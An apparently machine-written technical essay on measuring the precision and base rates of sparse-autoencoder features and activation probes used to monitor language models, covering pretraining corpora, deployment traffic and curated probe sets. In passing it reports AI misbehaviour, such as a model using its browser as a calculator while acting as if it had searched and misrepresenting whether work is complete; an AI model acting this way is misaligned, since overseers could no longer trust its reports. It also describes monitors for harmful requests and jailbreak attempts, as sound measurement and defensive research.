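Reading only the few texts that activate a feature most is the quickest way to label it, but this is misleading because precision tends to be highest at strong activations. Someone who saw the Arabic feature only above an activation of 5 would think its precision was nearly perfect. Bricken and colleagues found that many neurons with several unrelated meanings appear to have a single meaning if one reads only their top examples.

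To address this, they divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. One of the researchers scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which intervals came from features and which from neurons. The median interval scored 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretation better than those with weaker ones. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, did much the same for an image-recognition network, using ten intervals and images from the network's own training set.

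Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing the examples on more than 500 features. For each feature, they gave a language model 40 short examples of it firing and asked for a label. Labels written from top examples were concise and good at ruling out texts on which the feature does not fire, but they missed many of the weaker firings. Labels written from examples across the whole range covered more of the firings, though some were too vague to be useful. On average, the labels from top examples scored worse. Many evaluations would not reveal this because they also test the label on top examples.

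Sampling by deciles is easily confused with sampling by equal intervals of activation, but the two give different samples. Each decile holds a tenth of the firings, so the plain average of precision over deciles is the feature's overall precision. Equal intervals can hold very different numbers of firings. Suppose 70% of a feature's firings are weak, with 20% precision, 20% are moderate, with 75% precision, and 10% are strong, with 98% precision. A researcher who reads the same number of examples from each group and averages the results will report 64%. Weighting each group by its share of the firings gives the correct figure, 39%.

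Bricken and colleagues tried a fuller correction that also weighted tokens where the feature was off by their true frequency, but it was a poor way to score labels. Features fired on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, so almost all the weight fell on tokens where the feature was off, and a label could score well by nearly always predicting no firing. Precision avoids this problem because it counts only tokens where the feature fires.

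A feature's label can leave out much of what the feature responds to. For example, Neuronpedia, a website that publishes a dashboard of data for each of many features, labels one feature in the model Qwen3-4B "Dates, numbers, and times". The name of the labelling method, "np_max-act-logits", suggests that it used the feature's strongest activations and the output tokens the feature favours. The feature fires on 1.04% of about 2.1 million tokens, or about 21,800 times. The label may well be right, but a few top examples are weak evidence about the other 21,000 or so activations.

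### Features that hardly ever fire

Sampling across the range requires enough firings to sample from. Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public web corpus. In an average layer, 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times, including 15% that never fired.

Those figures depend heavily on the text. On a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, which Paulo and colleagues consider closer to the dictionary's training data, only 15% of features fired fewer than 200 times and 1% never fired. The figures also depend on context length. On RedPajama-v2, the share of silent features fell from 15% with the 256-token passages used in the first count to 5% with 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the dictionary. Many features that were silent in the first count were therefore not dead. In a smaller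 dictionary of 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to its dataset.

Some rare features probably don't detect rare concepts. Of the 4,096 features in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 never fired in 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The researchers could interpret almost none of the second group, suspected that SAE training had produced them by accident, and left both groups out of their analysis. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found that over half of one dictionary's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these rare features detected the same direction, with 95% of them firing on one input.

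Public dashboards often use much smaller samples. Many Neuronpedia pages use 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that fires once per million tokens will fire about three times on average in a sample of that size. If its firings are independent, it has a 4% chance of never firing and an 18% chance of firing at most once.

Suppose a feature fires about once per million tokens, and the concept is present the first three times it fires. A feature with a true precision of only 37% would produce that result one time in twenty. Ruling out a precision below 95% by the same standard takes 59 firings without an error, or about 59 million tokens. In practice it takes more, because firings cluster in documents and those on the same web page are not independent observations. The 100 million tokens that Bricken and colleagues used would be about enough for a feature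 this rare, provided it made no mistakes.

Three features with "Arabic" in their labels differ in how often they fire and which output tokens they promote. Neuronpedia gives one in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B a firing rate of 0.001%, or about 30 firings in the sample. Its label is about Arabic phrases and terms, but the tokens it promotes most include "Men", "outfit" and "proceedings", and none is in Arabic script. The label may still be right, since a feature can respond to one thing and promote another, but the mismatch is a reason to look at more than 30 firings. A feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 9B fires on 0.011% of tokens, about 350 times, and Neuronpedia lists only Arabic-script tokens among those it promotes most. The third, in GPT-2 small, fires about 440 times and, according to Neuronpedia, promotes English words such as "Arabic", "Arab" and "Hebrew". It appears to respond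 to discussion of Arabic rather than to Arabic text, so comparing its firing rate with the other two would not show how much Arabic the corpora contain.

### Which text the public dashboards use

The dashboards for these three features draw on three different corpora, and newer ones add to the variety.

| Model | Text on the dashboard | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenWebText | 3.1 million |
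| Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | 3.1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | The Pile, uncopyrighted version | 3.1 million |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B | The Pile, uncopyrighted version | 2.1 million |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | The Pile, uncopyrighted version | 100.6 million |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat model | LMSYS and OpenAssistant chats | 121.9 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | "Various" | not stated |

The sample for Neuronpedia's dashboards on the Gemma 3 base model is 32 times the older size, so a feature that fires once per million tokens should appear about 100 times. But the Qwen3 samples, including the one that Neuronpedia uses for the 32-billion-parameter model, are smaller than the one for GPT-2. The samples come from web text and books, except for the Gemma 3 chat model, where Neuronpedia takes its examples from conversations.

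Neuronpedia lists the dataset for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, only as "Various", which is too vague to attach a base rate to. The site's developers announced these dashboards in Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (November 2025), which explains that the strongest examples appear in separate lists for chat and other text. The same post reports that they replaced many of the labels for Gemma 2 features with ones from a newer method. A label can change while the feature and the corpus stay the same, so anyone who quotes a label should record when they read it.

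In most of these cases, the dashboard text substitutes for the model's training data. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained its SAEs for the Gemma 3 base models on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. Google has that text, but the public dashboard uses the Pile. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for seven Qwen models, likewise used "in-house pretraining data", which outsiders cannot sample. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders (relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation) on 10 billion tokens of RedPajama-V2. Paulo and colleagues describe that corpus as similar in mix to the training data of the first Llama, an older model.

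Better measurements are possible when developers publish their training data. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) trained sparse dictionaries for SmolLM2, a family of small open models, on the original corpus. The data mixture had changed during the larger model's training, so the paper used the mixture from the final stage. Anyone measuring the base rate of a concept "in the training data" faces the same choice of mixture, and an average over the whole run may give a different answer from the final stage.

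### The case for pretraining text, and its limits

Pretraining text is broad, so a false-alarm rate measured on it covers many kinds of text that lack the concept, including kinds no researcher would have thought to test. If the corpus is public, anyone can repeat the count. Pretraining text is also close to the data the model was trained on, which matters for claims about what training shaped a feature to do.

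For most current models the last two advantages conflict, because the text that shaped the weights is secret and the corpora that anyone can sample shaped them only in part or not at all. Paulo and colleagues found that using examples from the dataset used to train the SAE made little difference to the quality of a label. That is plausible, since a label needs only a few dozen typical firings and most large corpora will supply them. But in the same study, the share of features that never fired was fifteen times as high on one public corpus as on the other. A public corpus is therefore usually good enough for writing labels, but researchers who measure a rate on one should name the corpus and should not present the result as the rate in the model's training data.

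High precision on pretraining text also doesn't prove that the model has learned the concept. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Such features are so easy to describe that the shuffled network's features had a higher median score on the automated interpretability test than the real network's, even though they only reflected regularities in the text. Researchers who want to claim that a feature has a function in the model therefore also need to look at its effects. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the transformer became worse at predicting Arabic script. Someone who only wants to know whether a token is Arabic doesn't need this evidence, because a feature that merely reflects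 the text is still a good sign of what the text contains.

The most serious weakness is that many concepts that matter for safety are rare in ordinary text. If a concept occurs at one token in ten million, a dashboard of 3.1 million tokens will probably contain no instance of it, and even 100 million tokens will contain only about ten. More text helps, and so does looking for the concept first. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) announced a public set of web text with 10.2 billion tokens in 95 million short chunks, tagged for 16,790 concepts. A concept found in one chunk in a million would have about 95 chunks there, enough to estimate a rough hit rate. But at that frequency, false tags can outnumber true ones. If the tagging process wrongly applied a given tag to one chunk in 100,000, about 950 chunks would carry it in error, and someone would have to read all the chunks with that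 tag to find the 95 that belong.

Even a perfect search of this kind finds only what people have written. Web pages, novels and news reports often discuss deception, so a researcher could use them to measure how reliably a feature indicates that topic. But a model reading a story about a liar is not deceiving anyone. If the label "deception" means that the model is misleading its user, pretraining text may contain almost no positive cases, however much the researcher samples.

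## Measuring on deployment traffic

Pretraining text lacks positive cases of a model deceiving its users, because this can only happen while people are using the model. Those cases have to come from conversations. The differences between deployment traffic and web text change both how common a concept is and when a feature fires.

### How use differs from web text

A chat model receives each conversation inside a template, which puts special tokens around every turn to show who is speaking. Web pages hardly ever contain these tokens, so a firing rate measured on web text leaves them out, even though they can carry a lot of information. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Using only the activations at the token that closes the user's turn worked about as well as taking each feature's highest activation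 anywhere in the text.

The model also writes part of the traffic. A transformer computes its activations at a token from that token and the ones before it, so they are the same whether the model wrote the token or is reading it in a transcript. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) relied on this in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*. They trained small classifiers on SAE features from conversations that another model had written, and the classifiers could still track seven topics, such as law and healthcare, in replies that Gemma 3 wrote. A feature therefore doesn't need separate rates for reading and writing the same text. But a model's replies have their own patterns, which another model's transcripts may not contain.

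Agent traffic also includes tool output, such as search results, files and error messages, which neither the user nor the model wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls. A feature also has more chances to misfire in a long session. If false firings are independent and average one per million tokens, about 59% of 900,000-token sessions would contain at least one.

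### Public chat logs as stand-ins

Conversations are private, so only developers and the companies that run a model in their own products can sample real traffic. Outsiders mostly use public chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M collects conversations with various models, so the model under study would not have written many of the replies. WildChat collected a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published.

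People who agree to this may avoid sensitive subjects, and the models they used are now several generations old. The chats are also short. In a random sample that Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew from WildChat for *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, about 67% of conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few of the conversations resembled the work people now give to agents.

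Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, could check how much these biases matter by comparing misbehaviour rates on WildChat with those in OpenAI's production data. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and used a language model to grade the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. For three GPT-5 models, the WildChat rates were within about a factor of three of the production rates on average. However, the range covering 95% of the predictions extended to a factor of 11, so a rate of 10 in 100,000 on WildChat could correspond to about 1 to 110 in 100,000 in production. For the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting whether work is complete, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

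These are rates of behaviour, but anyone with an open-weight model could use the same method to count how often a feature fires. Generating new replies updates the model's side of the conversation, but the users' messages still date from 2023 and 2024.

No fixed factor converts a firing rate on WildChat into one for production. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two of Anthropic's text classifiers to each flag 0.1% of WildChat. In production, one flagged 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. Part of this roughly twofold gap may arise because the classifiers guarded different models.

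### Feature drift

Developers who fine-tune a base model (one that has only been pretrained) into a chat model may want to reuse the base model's SAE and its labels. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the base models' activations on web text, then measured how much of the variance in other activations these SAEs failed to reproduce.

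Switching from web text to LMSYS-Chat-1M, still with the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. The change of text therefore raised it about twice as much as the fine-tuning did. The total degradation was only about 9% compared with SAEs trained directly on the chat models and chat data. The Qwen2.5 models showed very little degradation, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training data.

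However, an SAE can reconstruct both models' activations well while using different features for each. Galichin and colleagues ran each pair of models on identical web text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially (a cosine similarity below 0.9). These were 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share between 18 and 67 of them.

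They call this feature drift. Fine-tuning changes when existing features fire, so a label written for the base model may not describe what the feature does in the chat model. The overlap figures probably overstate the problem for an average token, because they come only from tokens chosen for their differences. Each SAE also keeps exactly the 100 strongest features, so a small shift can replace the weakest of them without changing the meaning much.

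Galichin and colleagues also compared how features respond to harmful requests in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, at the last token before the reply. They then listed the 64 features with the largest differences in each model. The two lists shared 5 features. This is far more than chance would produce, since two random lists of 64 would share a feature about one time in sixteen. Still, most of the features that best indicate a harmful request in one model are not among the best in the other. Some of the difference may come from the input format, because the chat model received its template and the base model received plain text.

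A feature's hit rate and false-alarm rate can change when the model changes, even on the same text. The base rate of something the model does can also change with every release, whereas the base rate of something the user writes, such as a medication dose, doesn't depend on the model in this way. According to Williams and colleagues, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Traffic from earlier models would not have shown how common it would become. A base rate measured on deployment traffic is therefore specific to both the model and the inputs.

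### Which features the dictionary contains

A feature has no rates if the SAE's dictionary doesn't contain it, and what the dictionary contains depends on the text used to train the SAE. In a 2024 experiment that Galichin and colleagues cite, researchers trained two SAEs on activations from the same chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on LMSYS-Chat-1M and the other on the Pile, with the chat template around both kinds of text. Each explained more of the variance on the kind of text it was trained on.

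| | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| SAE trained on web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The researchers then labelled the three features in each SAE whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless instructions. In the chat-trained SAE, two fired on template tokens at the end of harmful requests, and one fired on template tokens at the end of harmless requests. In the web-trained SAE, one feature behaved much like the chat-trained SAE's harmless-request feature. Another fired on template tokens but often at the end of the model's reply, and the third fired on newlines, often in texts about chemistry. The web-trained SAE also had a feature that fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the researchers thought it represented mentions of harm in general.

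The researchers' explanation was that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful requests, so a dictionary of limited size learns features for the more common concept. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model with one SAE per dataset, and they described their labelling as shallow. If the explanation is right, a concept's base rate in the SAE's training text affects whether the SAE learns a feature for it. Someone looking for "harmful request" in a web-trained dictionary may find only "mention of harm", which could cause many false alarms on harmless text such as history homework.

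Smith and colleagues compared training a new SAE on chats with fine-tuning an existing one on chats. Both helped, and neither was clearly better, so they recommend fine-tuning on a small amount of chat data, which takes less compute. Fine-tuning changes the features, so anyone who does it should check the old labels and measure the rates again.

Even the fine-tuned SAEs closed only about half the gap to a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations to detect harmful requests. A single SAE feature did much worse, and it took about 20 features to fit even the training examples. This helps explain why developers' production monitors are mostly linear classifiers, which researchers call probes (unrelated to probe sets). A linear classifier scores activations along one direction chosen for a purpose, so the rates defined for features also apply to it.

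### Ten million messages a day

Suppose a company monitors 10 million messages a day for a concept that occurs in one of every 100,000 messages. Its detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and these rates would look excellent on a balanced test.

| | Messages per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 100 | 90 |
| Concept absent | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

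The precision is 0.9%, or about one true alarm in 112. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 105 people working eight hours a day. For half the alarms to be true at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

A firing is still useful because it multiplies the odds by 900 and narrows the search from 10 million messages to about 10,000, which the company can pass to a slower and more accurate detector. If the second detector keeps 90% of the true alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones, 81 true and about 100 false alarms remain each day. But the second detector has to achieve that 99% on messages the first one misclassified, and these may be harder than average to get right.

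It therefore helps if the two detectors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers' scores on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They found that the scores of an activation classifier and a text classifier were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers.

### Figures from live products

Their full system also works in two stages. A linear classifier reads the model's activations on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran it in "shadow" mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The first stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. On 10 million messages, those rates would give 550,000 referrals and 5,000 flags. If the second stage's verdicts were all correct, the first stage's precision was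 about 0.9%, as low as in the invented example. This is acceptable because the first stage takes little compute and refuses nothing by itself.

For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an earlier system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. That is a net difference of about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. Both this figure and the 0.05% are firing rates. A system that flags 0.05% of traffic cannot have a false-alarm rate much above 0.05%, but anywhere from almost none to almost all of its flags could be correct.

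*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of input. Its classifiers use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless inputs included coding prompts from a Google product, security questions that experts chose because they resemble attacks, and coding prompts that contained whole code repositories and averaged over 900,000 tokens. Three of the classifiers differ mainly in how they combine token scores.

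| Score based on | False alarms, coding prompts | False alarms, security questions | False alarms, long prompts | Hit rate, short attacks | Hit rate, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 86% | 1% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 90% | 100% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 91% | 97% |

The three versions of the classifier perform similarly on short coding prompts and short attacks. On long prompts, averaging across tokens dilutes attacks that take up only a few lines, and the classifier misses nearly all of them. Using the highest-scoring tokens creates more chances for a false alarm as the prompt gets longer, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2 and a firing is almost no evidence of an attack. The version with a ten-token window avoids both problems, but its false-alarm rate is nearly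 ten times as high on harmless security questions as on coding prompts. A product for security engineers would therefore have far more false alarms than a general coding assistant. Kramár and colleagues' work informed the monitors that Google deployed, but these rates come from test sets, and the long prompts are artificial.

To measure precision, someone has to check the alarms. *ADR* (2026) describes a security system for companies' AI agents that reads the text of sessions rather than activations. Analysts judged 34% of the sessions sent to them to be true positives, 17% to be true but not malicious, and 49% to be false. Most of the 17% came from the company's own security staff testing its defences. Precision is 51% if the concept is "an attack technique" and 34% if it is "a malicious attack". Many of the false alarms came from long sessions, such as analyses of large codebases.

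Occasionally, a false-alarm rate can be measured without reviewers because the correct labels are already known. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, along with 5.38% of about 300,000 production conversations. All the production conversations were real, so 5.38% is the false-alarm rate, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 18. The false-alarm rate still depends on how "test" is defined, because many of the false alarms came from users who were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

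SAE features are also used in production. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a classifier that uses SAE features from a small Llama model to detect names, addresses and other personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. It kept its hit rate better than classifiers on raw activations when the researchers moved from artificial training text to real messages. Most earlier comparisons, including that of Smith and colleagues, had found that SAE features worked less well than raw activations on unfamiliar data. Goodfire suggests the difference may come from the larger shift in data, the use of Japanese, and the need to classify single tokens instead of whole prompts.

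### Traffic that changes

A measurement on deployment traffic can go out of date quickly. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates over about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may account for some of this variation.

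A new model has no traffic before its release, so Williams and colleagues replay recent conversations up to a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Across three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. But the worst prediction for GPT-5.4, 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, was too low by a factor of 21; the actual rate was 35.2.

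Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product, and a smaller part to the age of the conversations. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The age of the traffic may matter less than expected, at least over a few months, and they suggest using only the most recent data to reduce its effect. An analyst who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can also reweight the old figures.

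Agents are harder to replay because the results of their tool calls depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. At first, a judge shown a real session and a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This approach could also supply realistic sessions for measuring a feature before release.

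### Traffic that nobody may read

Privacy rules limit what even a developer can measure. OpenAI analyses ChatGPT traffic only from users who allow it to use their data, and removes identifying information first. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' programs and conversations with attached files. Business users and automated programs may well use the model differently, so a feature may fire more or less often on the excluded traffic, and nobody can tell which from the included conversations.

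A program can count a feature's firings without anyone reading the messages, so a firing rate may be available even under strict access rules. Measuring precision requires more access, because a person or another model has to judge the content. In the Rakuten project, the researchers had no access to production data during training and had to train on artificial messages. They still had to run the final test on real messages to know whether the detector worked on them.

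### Too few confirmed positives

Rare concepts are hard to measure even with access to deployment traffic. If a concept occurs in one message in 100,000, someone would have to read about 300,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. As on pretraining text, the hit rate is harder to measure than precision because it depends on the misses. In the example of 10 million messages a day, the ten misses are among nearly 10 million messages that raised no alarm.

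Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling: sampling more heavily where positives are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose eight of the ten misses are among the 50,000 messages that scored just below the alarm threshold. A random 5,000 of those would contain 0.8 misses on average, compared with 0.005 in a random 5,000 of all the silent messages. The reviewers read one message in ten from that group, so each miss they find there counts as ten.

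This works well for a classifier that gives every message a score. It is less useful for an SAE feature with a threshold of zero, because the feature's activation is exactly zero on every message it misses, so those messages can't be ranked. The candidates then have to come from another source. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Doubling the rate would help with common failures, but a concept that occurs in one message in 100,000 would still occur in only one in 50,000. Teams that need dozens of positive cases of such a rare concept usually have to write them.

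## Measuring on curated probe sets

Researchers who write their own probe inputs can make the negatives differ from the positives in only one respect, and can produce enough cases of a rare concept to measure a hit rate. However, they also choose how common the concept is in the probe set and what it must be distinguished from, and several widely used measures depend on those choices.

### Templates and minimal pairs

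The easiest way to write many inputs is to fill the slots of a template. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used 15 templates to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Every name is a single token, so measuring performance only requires comparing the model's scores for the two names.

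Even so, results depend on how the probe set is built and scored. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The lower figure may come from different templates or a stricter definition of success.

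Templates can also contain accidental regularities. If the indirect object always came first, a component that responds to the first name would appear to identify indirect objects. For this task, *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) therefore uses both orders of the names in every template.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Comparing a feature's activation on the two inputs shows whether the difference affects the feature. To test whether a component contributes to the answer, researchers use activation patching. They copy the component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

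A pair isolates a difference between inputs, but it does not always show why the output changed. Dahiya and Blondin took prompts in which a name such as John appears twice and replaced the model's internal state at the second "John" with the state from the same prompt with "Alice" in that position. In the fully trained Pythia 160M, a small open model, the average score difference in favour of the right name fell from 3.79 to −0.33. Substituting a random vector of the same length lowered it to −0.34, so the drop came from losing the original state rather than from introducing the new name.

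For a feature labelled "medication doses", a probe set might contain 200 messages that mention a dose (positives) and 200 near misses, such as recipes and instructions for diluting fertiliser. Collecting 200 positives from traffic would take about 20 million messages if one in 100,000 mentioned a dose. If the feature fires on 180 of the positives in the probe set, its hit rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 85 to 93%. This interval covers only sampling error. People who write examples of a concept tend to make them explicit, so the feature may miss more of the cases that occur in practice.

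We learn less from the negatives. If the feature fires on none of the 200, we can rule out only false-alarm rates above about 1.5%, and for a concept this rare, even a 1% rate would mean that most firings were false alarms. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 negatives without a false alarm.

### Precision and AUROC on a balanced set

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, precision is the hit rate divided by the sum of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The invented feature with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate had a precision of 8% where its concept was rare, but its precision on a balanced set is 99%. The higher figure results from the researcher's decision to write as many positives as negatives, so it doesn't measure precision in use.

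Many papers instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, it is the same whether negatives are as common as positives or a million times more common. Two invented detectors show how much the AUROC can hide when the concept occurs in one input in 100,000.

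| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Its mistakes | 1% of negatives outscore every positive | 1% of positives score below every negative |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hit rate at the best threshold | 100% | 99% |
| Precision at that threshold | 0.1% | 100% |

Detector A raises about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. No threshold can improve this ratio because the worst negatives score higher than any positive. Detector B raises no false alarms.

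A high AUROC does not guarantee that a direction is useful for control. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a direction in the model's activations that separated prompts needing a tool, such as a web lookup, from prompts that did not, with an AUROC of 0.998 on held-out prompts. Subtracting the direction while the model wrote reduced needless tool calls from 176 to 126 on 209 messages from real users. With the product's hand-written tool rules in place, however, it raised the number of usable replies only from 91 to 93 out of 159, and the team did not deploy the change.

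Rarity also makes AUROC a poor way to choose between labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron or feature. One of their tests doubles the number of inputs a label covers by adding random ones, then checks whether the score falls. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 10,000 and the right label describes exactly those texts. A label that also covers as many other texts is worse, since the feature fires on only half of what it describes. But AUROC for predicting firings from the label falls only from 1 to 0.99995, because the extra texts are a tiny share of the texts on which the feature doesn't fire. The F1 score, which averages precision and hit rate, falls from 1 to 0.67.

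The sampling matters as much as the measure. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly, the correlation between label and activation fell for 99.9% of the units they tested, but it fell for only 60% when they used 25 of the inputs with the strongest activations and 25 random ones, a mixture that resembles common practice. F1 has the same weakness on a balanced set because it is calculated partly from precision, so it reflects a concept's rarity only if the set contains the concept at a realistic frequency.

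### Ten thousand documents among a hundred billion

Language identification provides an example of moving a classifier from a balanced test set to the web. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier for a rare language with 99% precision, 99% recall and a 0.01% false-alarm rate on a balanced test set. These figures are consistent with a test set of about 100 equally represented languages. In their example, the web has 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the rare language.

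| | Pages | Pages the classifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| In the language | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| In other languages | about 100 billion | about 10 million |

The precision is 0.1%, so only about one in 1,000 accepted pages is in the right language. The classifier's likelihood ratio is 9,900, higher than the 3,300 of the Arabic feature in the small transformer, but precision is low because the odds before the classifier runs are only one in 10 million. For half of the accepted pages to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10 million, which is too low to measure with an ordinary test set.

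Caswell and colleagues also applied a language-identification model covering 224 languages to a web crawl of about 100 billion documents. The model's median F1 on held-out test sets was 96.8%. When people checked samples of the crawled sentences in 17 languages, the median precision was 5.5%.

Rarity was only part of the problem, because the test sets also lacked the kinds of text that fooled the model. Half of the sentences labeled Oromo were English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times, since its letter sequences are common in Oromo. Only 16% of the sentences labeled Cherokee were Cherokee, even though its distinct script should make it easy to identify, because people use Cherokee letters to decorate English text. For Divehi, which also has its own script, 98.8% of the labels were correct.

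Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the false-alarm rate along with precision and recall, preferably for each major language separately. Unlike an overall false-alarm rate, the share of English sentences that the classifier mislabels as Nigerian Pidgin does not change with the mix of languages. For a dose feature, the equivalent would be separate false-alarm rates for recipes, fertiliser instructions and ordinary conversation.

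The whole web may also be the wrong population. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) revisits the example and points out that a language that is rare globally can be common locally. Louisiana Creole has a few thousand speakers and makes up almost none of the text on the web. But it is one of the two main languages in online groups devoted to reviving it, and a classifier that used such a group's own base rate could often recognise it.

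### What the set asks a component to tell apart

The kinds of negatives in a set affect precision even when their number stays the same. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models close nested brackets in code. Their templates call for one, two, three or four closing parentheses, each a single token. For each token, they built a set in which half the prompts required that token and the other half came evenly from the other three tasks. They counted an attention head or neuron as promoting a token if the score it gave that token was at least half the highest score it gave any token.

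A few components had high recall, but none had high precision. Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that models combine many unselective components. A component that promoted all four tokens on every prompt would have 100% recall and 50% precision on such a set. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b ranked the right token above the other three almost every time, while the full model was right 96% of the time. A component can therefore rank the right token first and still promote the wrong ones.

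A hypothetical component illustrates how much the result depends on the negatives. It promotes the four-parenthesis token on all 300 prompts that need it and on half of the prompts that need three.

| The 300 negatives | False promotions | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All need one parenthesis | 0 | 100% |
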